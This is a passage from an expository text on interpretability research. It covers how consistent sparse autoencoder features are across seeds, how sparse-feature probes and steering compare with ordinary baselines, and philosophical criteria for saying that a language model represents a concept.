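Another control is to train the SAE again on the same language model, changing only the seed, a number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs discover features that the model already has, the two SAEs should find mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs of 32,768 features on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both times. This threshold is far above chance,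 since two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1, but it still allows matched directions to be about 45° apart.

By this rule, only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

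Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was 86.5% accurate at predicting which passages activate it. The closest feature in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions.

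The overlap also depends on how researchers train the SAE. It fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Absorption becomes less common when more features are active, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the low overlap. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activations were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found over 90% overlap in GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Very small dictionaries are even more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE five times, and an average of 93.3% of the features matched between runs.

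Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Individual results can still hold. If adding a direction makes a model write about inflation, that effect doesn't depend on whether another SAE would have found the same direction. But a single feature for inflation in one SAE doesn't show that the model has a single unit for it, because another SAE might divide the same activations differently.

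The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' economic features, which all come from one SAE. We don't know how many would reappear if that SAE were retrained, since it has a different design and belongs to a different model. The total contribution of a topic such as unemployment might stay the same even if the individual features changed. One could test this by retraining the SAE, assigning the new features to topics and explaining the same forecasts.

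Comparing the SAE with others in the Gemma Scope collection would not be an independent test. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all of these SAEs started from the same seed, so features in two of them may be alike partly because of their shared starting point. Archetypal SAEs are designed to give more consistent features, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their improvement to shared starting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting how many features recur across seeds as well as reconstruction error.

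### Different features for the same space

Two SAEs can represent the same concept without having any matching features. Suppose a model represents a concept on a circle, as Llama does with the days of the week. One SAE learns three features that point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three that point at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest features in the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match under the 0.7 rule. But both SAEs can reconstruct every point on the circle. For the point at 60°, the first adds its features at 0° and 120°, while the second uses a single feature.

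Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds and found that a feature of one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

| Study | Activations | Features in the SAE | Average share found in another run |
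|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward block | About 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward block | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | About 75% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B, layer 16 | 15 | 93.3% |

The shares rise as the dictionaries get smaller, but the studies also differ in their models and matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule that required the encoder weights to match too.

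The unstable features, those that failed to reappear, had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to the form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. There is therefore more reason to doubt that a feature is a unit of the model if it responds to a particular fragment of spelling than if it responds to a phrase or a grammatical role.

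As a group, however, the unstable features lay in a similar region of activation space in each SAE. The directions that best summarised them in one run summarised those from other runs almost as well. This supports the idea that different SAEs divide up the same space in different ways. But the region is large, with an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Agreement on such a large region is much weaker than agreement on a feature, and it doesn't identify which directions in the region belong to any particular concept.

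Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Researchers studying a concept could therefore use only features that recur, though they would need to train several SAEs to find them.

### One neuron in two collections of text

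A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts researchers use to find it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same neuron in BERT seemed to mean different things in different text collections, which they called an interpretability illusion. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, mention the possible explanation that the neurons have several meanings.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on dates, 8 on prices and 4 on telephone numbers. Its 20 strongest examples might all be dates in a collection of history books, which contain few prices, and all be prices in a collection of financial news with few full dates. Two researchers, each using one of these collections, would then give the neuron different names, and each name would fit that researcher's examples. Testing the descriptions on new passages from the same collection wouldn't expose the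 problem, because the strongest examples would still be of the same kind. Each researcher would have to test the description on the other's collection.

This is a particular risk when researchers take a feature's name from one kind of text and use it on another, as Chen and colleagues did when they applied Neuronpedia's labels to news. It can also affect probes, such as Hu and colleagues' single left–right probe, which was less accurate on statements from new sources.

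### Sparse features against ordinary probes

If sparse features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels than one trained on thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

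For each text in a task, they took the last token's vector from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and ran it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the task's "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with methods that used the original vector, including ordinary logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted trees.

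The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data, because choosing methods by their test results would favour the larger set of methods. They did this twice, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also gave no meaningful advantage when there were few examples, when one answer was rare or when some of the training labels were wrong.

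Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison could produce such a result:

| What the SAE probe uses | What the ordinary probes use | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% of tasks |
| Each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these | Last token, or a learned weighted average of all tokens | 8.7% |

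More than half of the SAEs' new wins in the rise from 2.2% to 19.6% disappeared once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. The last two rows come from a random sample of 60 tasks.

SAE probes also performed worse on new kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate that the language matters.

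The descriptions were sometimes wrong. A feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other descriptions were accurate but revealed a flaw in the data. One feature that fired mainly on punctuation separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This discovery is useful, but an ordinary probe could have led to it too. When the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

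A single feature did have an advantage on a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three large language models differed from the label on a quarter of the sentences. On those sentences, a classifier using one feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. One possible reason is that the ordinary probe could learn the labellers' consistent mistakes, while a single fixed feature could not.

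Kantamneni and colleagues don't think their results refute SAEs. Even a perfect list of a model's features might help probes only slightly, because ordinary probes already do well with enough examples. They also cite studies in which sparse features helped remove bias from a classifier, and one in which SAE features were worse than the model's own neurons at separating facts about geography. Their evidence does favour an ordinary probe for detecting a concept that researchers can already label, but an SAE is more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

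### Steering with well-chosen features

A direction that is poor for detection could still be good for steering. AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests steering by giving a model ordinary instructions while steering it towards an unrelated concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

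In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, with a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gave it an overall score of 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The concept was clearly present, but the answer did not follow the instruction and scored zero.

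Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple methods steer better than SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt works much better than the other approaches. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAE features in that comparison were badly chosen. They selected features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums rather than Neuronpedia's labels. Users of these forums tag their own questions with subjects such as "baseball", so Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and rarely active in other posts. After leaving out rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept up to 50 pairs of features and tags per forum.

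With these features, steering on several forums matched AxBench's published results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each concept. It still scored below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, they obtained roughly the poor results that Wu and colleagues had reported. So the difference is unlikely to come from some unrelated change in their setup, but the two tests differ in several ways:

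| | SAE test in AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Neuronpedia | Tags on forum posts |
| Features | Not selected for a close match to labelled text | The best matches from each forum |
| Steering strength | One for all features | Chosen separately for each feature |
| Active features per token | More | About 10 or 11 |

The last difference seems to matter little, because SAEs with more active features steered about as well. The selected features steered better than random ones, even when both had their original Neuronpedia labels.

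The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their own concepts, and its score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher with the forum tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier to work into an answer, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. LoRA would also have had to work for any concept, whereas the SAE was tested only on concepts for which it had a good feature.

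The concept ratings are more informative about what the features mean. On these ratings alone, steering with the selected features came close to prompting, so the labels mostly described the features' effects correctly. Steering lost more of its points on fluency and following instructions. This remained largely true without the filter for features likely to affect the output, so features chosen only by where they fire also tended to produce the matching subject, even on instructions unrelated to the forum posts. That is a good check against the BERT illusion, though it tests only what a feature does when someone turns it up, not whether it fires on every mention of the subject.

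The ratings probably understate some of the effects. A feature for cavalry changed an answer about a chicken into one about a horse, and a feature for Spain produced a code comment in Spanish, but both outputs received a zero for the concept. However, Jørgensen and Hansen were unable to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs.

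## From a decodable concept to a claim about what the model represents

Even if a feature passes every control, recurs in every training run and steers the model's output, we may still doubt that the model represents the concept the feature is named after. In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation between the input and the output, so every model trivially has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. They typically require that a representation carries information about something, that the system uses it because of that information, and that it can be wrong.

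Representations differ from mere signs in that they can be wrong. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that a word starts with S only if the word does start with S. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this would rule out misrepresentation if representing something were the same as carrying information about it. Probing studies use a weaker notion of information, a correlation that holds across many texts and can fail in a particular one.

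### Three criteria for probing studies

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these requirements into criteria that researchers can test with probes. Activations represent a property of the text if they meet all three:

- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs.
- Use: the model gets worse at its task if we reduce this information and leave everything else in the activations alone.
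- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, have the wrong value for a particular input.

Containing information about a property is a weak requirement. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Testing whether the model uses that information is much harder, because nobody can see directly how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore uses the simplest probes that succeed as stand-ins for those layers. A proper ablation has to make all of these probes less certain.

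Harding measures the uncertainty as entropy. Suppose that for the word "short", a probe gives S a probability of 0.96 and divides the rest evenly among the other 25 letters. The entropy is 0.43 bits. If the probe gives all 26 letters the same probability after the ablation, the entropy is 4.70 bits, the maximum.

By this standard, removing the first-letter direction from GPT-J's embeddings was a weak ablation, because the correct letter still had the highest value for most tokens. Accuracy might therefore have dropped only slightly even if the model relied on that information.

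The ablation of the "short" feature in Gemma-2-2B is better evidence of use, because its effect depended on the S component of the feature's direction. Harding also proposes checking, as a control for such tests, that probes for other properties give about the same predictions after the ablation. In this case, probes should still identify "short" as an adjective and predict its last letter.

### What a mistake about S would look like

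In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher can correct the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then labels the sentence grammatical, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

We can apply the same test to first letters. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the first letter of "psalm", which starts with P but sounds as if it starts with S. The table shows three possible results.

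| Letter the probes find | Model's answer | Answer after correcting the vector to P | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | P | The vector misrepresents the first letter |
| P | S | No correction needed | The vector is right, but a later step goes wrong |
| S | P | P | The probes are wrong, or the model gets the letter from elsewhere |

When the S feature fails to activate on "short", the gap is in the sparse autoencoder, so this is not a case of the model misrepresenting the word.

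Even in the first row of the table, the vector may instead represent the word's first sound. It would then be correct for "psalm", and the error would be in the model's use of it for spelling. Researchers could check this with "cent", which starts with the sound but not the letter, and "sugar", which starts with the letter but not the sound. Whether a vector is wrong thus depends on what it is supposed to represent, which Harding judges relative to a task the researcher specifies.

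### Accurate maps and successful trips

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a similar account but leaves out misrepresentation. For him, a state counts as a representation if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. He compares representations to maps. Someone whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do as well as someone with a perfect map, as long as both stay on the highways, but someone who reads an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost.

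Yetman's examples are a good reason not to infer a misrepresentation from a wrong answer, or an accurate representation from a right one. They are less of a problem for Harding's criterion, which requires only that a representation could be wrong. The highway map meets this criterion because it is wrong about most of the city.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two places in the city. Similarly, a representation of first letters should help explain how a model sorts words alphabetically and writes alliteration. The ablations in GPT-J and Gemma measured only how well the models name the first letter, so they support a narrower claim about that task.

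### Rotated colours

Yetman thinks some language models do have representations, and one of his main examples is about colour. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave a GPT model 60 examples of RGB codes with their colour names. An RGB code gives the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so orange is [255, 165, 0]. The examples came from a limited part of the colour spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part.

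The model could have memorised the names of many codes from web pages. The researchers therefore also rotated the codes, which changed the code paired with each name but preserved the relations between colours. For example, moving the last number to the front changes red from [255, 0, 0] to [0, 255, 0], which is normally green, and orange from [255, 165, 0] to [0, 255, 165]. Both codes now have the wrong names, but the distance between them is still 165. In another condition, the researchers paired codes and names at random.

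| Codes | Correct name among the model's top three answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 34% |
| Rotated | 36% |
| Shuffled | 13% |

Memorised pairs can't explain the result for rotated codes. The model must have used the examples to work out how the codes relate to the names, and probably also used information about how the named colours relate to each other. Patel and Pavlick suggest that models trained only on text may learn enough conceptual structure to be connected to the world with little further data.

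The result doesn't show how complete this structure is. Even with three guesses, the model failed on almost two thirds of the colours, although the scoring was strict and would have marked "wine" wrong if the answer was "dark red". A simpler rule could explain some of the successes. In the rotation above, dark colours still have low numbers, so a model could learn to put "dark" in the name whenever the numbers are low. This rule would work equally well on original and rotated codes and fail on shuffled ones, but it requires much less than a map of colour space.

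Yetman considers a representation of colour space the natural explanation for the colour scores, but he argues that behaviour alone can never prove that a system has a representation. For example, a driver who reaches a school by a new route may have a map, or may just have taken every right turn. The scores describe only the model's answers, so confirming the explanation would require looking at its activations.

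Researchers have done this for the Othello model. They first showed that it didn't depend on memorised games. After training on data with a quarter of the possible games missing, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. Other researchers then changed the activations so that one of the opponent's squares appeared to belong to the player, and the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. In effect, they had created a misrepresentation, because the activations now described a board that didn't exist. For colour, one could change the activations for one colour code to match those for a nearby colour and check whether the model gives the nearby colour's name.

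### Finding "tax" without finding a belief about taxes

Even when a model clearly represents a concept, we may not know what it represents about that concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding concepts from finding propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "taxes are too high". An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

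Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one feature for taxes and another for being too high. Both could fire on all of these sentences:

- Taxes are too high.
- Taxes are not too high.
- If taxes are too high, companies will move abroad.
- The senator thinks taxes are too high.

A feature for "not" would distinguish the second sentence from the first, but a list of active features doesn't show what the "not" applies to. "Taxes are not too high, but rents are" and "Rents are not too high, but taxes are" contain the same words and make opposite claims. In practice, there are far too many propositions for an autoencoder to have a separate feature for each. A thousand subjects with a thousand simple claims about each would make a million claims, almost eight times the number of features in the dictionary Chen and colleagues used for economic forecasts.

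Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't show what attitude the model takes toward it. In Chalmers's example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Someone who found only "70 degrees" inside it wouldn't know whether this was the current temperature or the target. Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough to include thermostats, so that researchers can study the goals and models of AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. Depicting a political view and holding one also differ in attitude, so finding a direction for conservatism doesn't show which of the two a model is doing.

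Probes fitted to whole statements can also fail to find beliefs. Yetman discusses a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a Llama model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were right 72 to 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, sometimes to below chance. If a probe had detected what the model takes to be true, its classification should have flipped when the statement was negated. These probes had probably detected some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples.

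Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. To log the belief that taxes are too high, researchers would need to find a state that is present when the model accepts the claim and absent when the model merely supposes it or attributes it to a senator. Changing that state should also change the model's answers to related questions, such as whether to cut taxes.

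### Concepts a model can put into words

Neither a probe nor an ablation shows whether the model could name a concept if asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the activations that let a model name a concept. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when a shared workspace broadcasts it to many processes in the brain.

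Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream vector at that layer, and h_final is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The matrix J describes how a small change in h affects h_final, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Apart from a scaling step, multiplying h by J and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because an activation might lead to a particular word in one prompt without generally making the model more likely to say it.

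Each token has its own direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split whole concept vectors into a J-space part, which typically made up only 6 to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainders with changes of the same size.

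Some of this difference follows from how the J-lens works, since it selects directions by their effect on the model's words. Another test gives clearer evidence that a model can use a property without having it ready to report. The researchers gave the model a passage that called for a verb in the past tense. When they asked only for the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top ten words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. A probe for tense might well have succeeded in both cases, so a successful probe does not show that the model has a property ready to report.

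Anthropic says that when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". It also says that once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Using the concept in several ways is closer to the general use that Yetman asks for than success on a single task is. It doesn't imply that the model is aware of France in the way a person might be, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

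The J-lens finds only single-token concepts. For a black hole, it might show just "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use the first token as a clue, have the model generate complete phrases, and score each phrase against the original activation. They tested this on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts for each. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases, so the main difficulty is generating the right phrase.

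Longer phrases don't solve Chalmers's problem. If a lens returns "taxes", "not" and "too high", we still don't know what the "not" applies to or whether the model accepts the claim.

### Doing without a theory of representation

One could accept all these results and see no need to say that a model represents anything. If a direction predicts a label on new text, and changing the direction changes the output as expected, the word "represents" may add nothing. Harding mentions a stronger possibility, that talk of representation is entirely misleading. Any correct explanation would then describe only the arithmetic on the vectors or the relation between inputs and outputs.

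Prediction and intervention are enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to find texts about inflation needs to know the detector's precision and recall, and someone who wants to steer a model needs to know the side effects. We could even describe the "psalm" test without the word "represents", since it consists of changing a vector and recording the model's answer.

The main argument for keeping the word "representation" is that it unites results that would otherwise be separate. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. The squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are can explain all its routes, while an account in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each one. Similarly, anyone who claims that a model represents first letters should expect the same activations to matter when it sorts words alphabetically. But researchers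 can test that without agreeing on a definition, much as neuroscientists study how the brain represents places while philosophers still disagree about what representation is.

The dispute therefore makes little practical difference for letters, as long as researchers run the relevant ablations and corrections. It matters more for beliefs. Before looking for a model's belief that taxes are too high, researchers have to decide what would count as believing it, as opposed to writing in the voice of someone who does, and that requires at least a rough theory of what a belief is.
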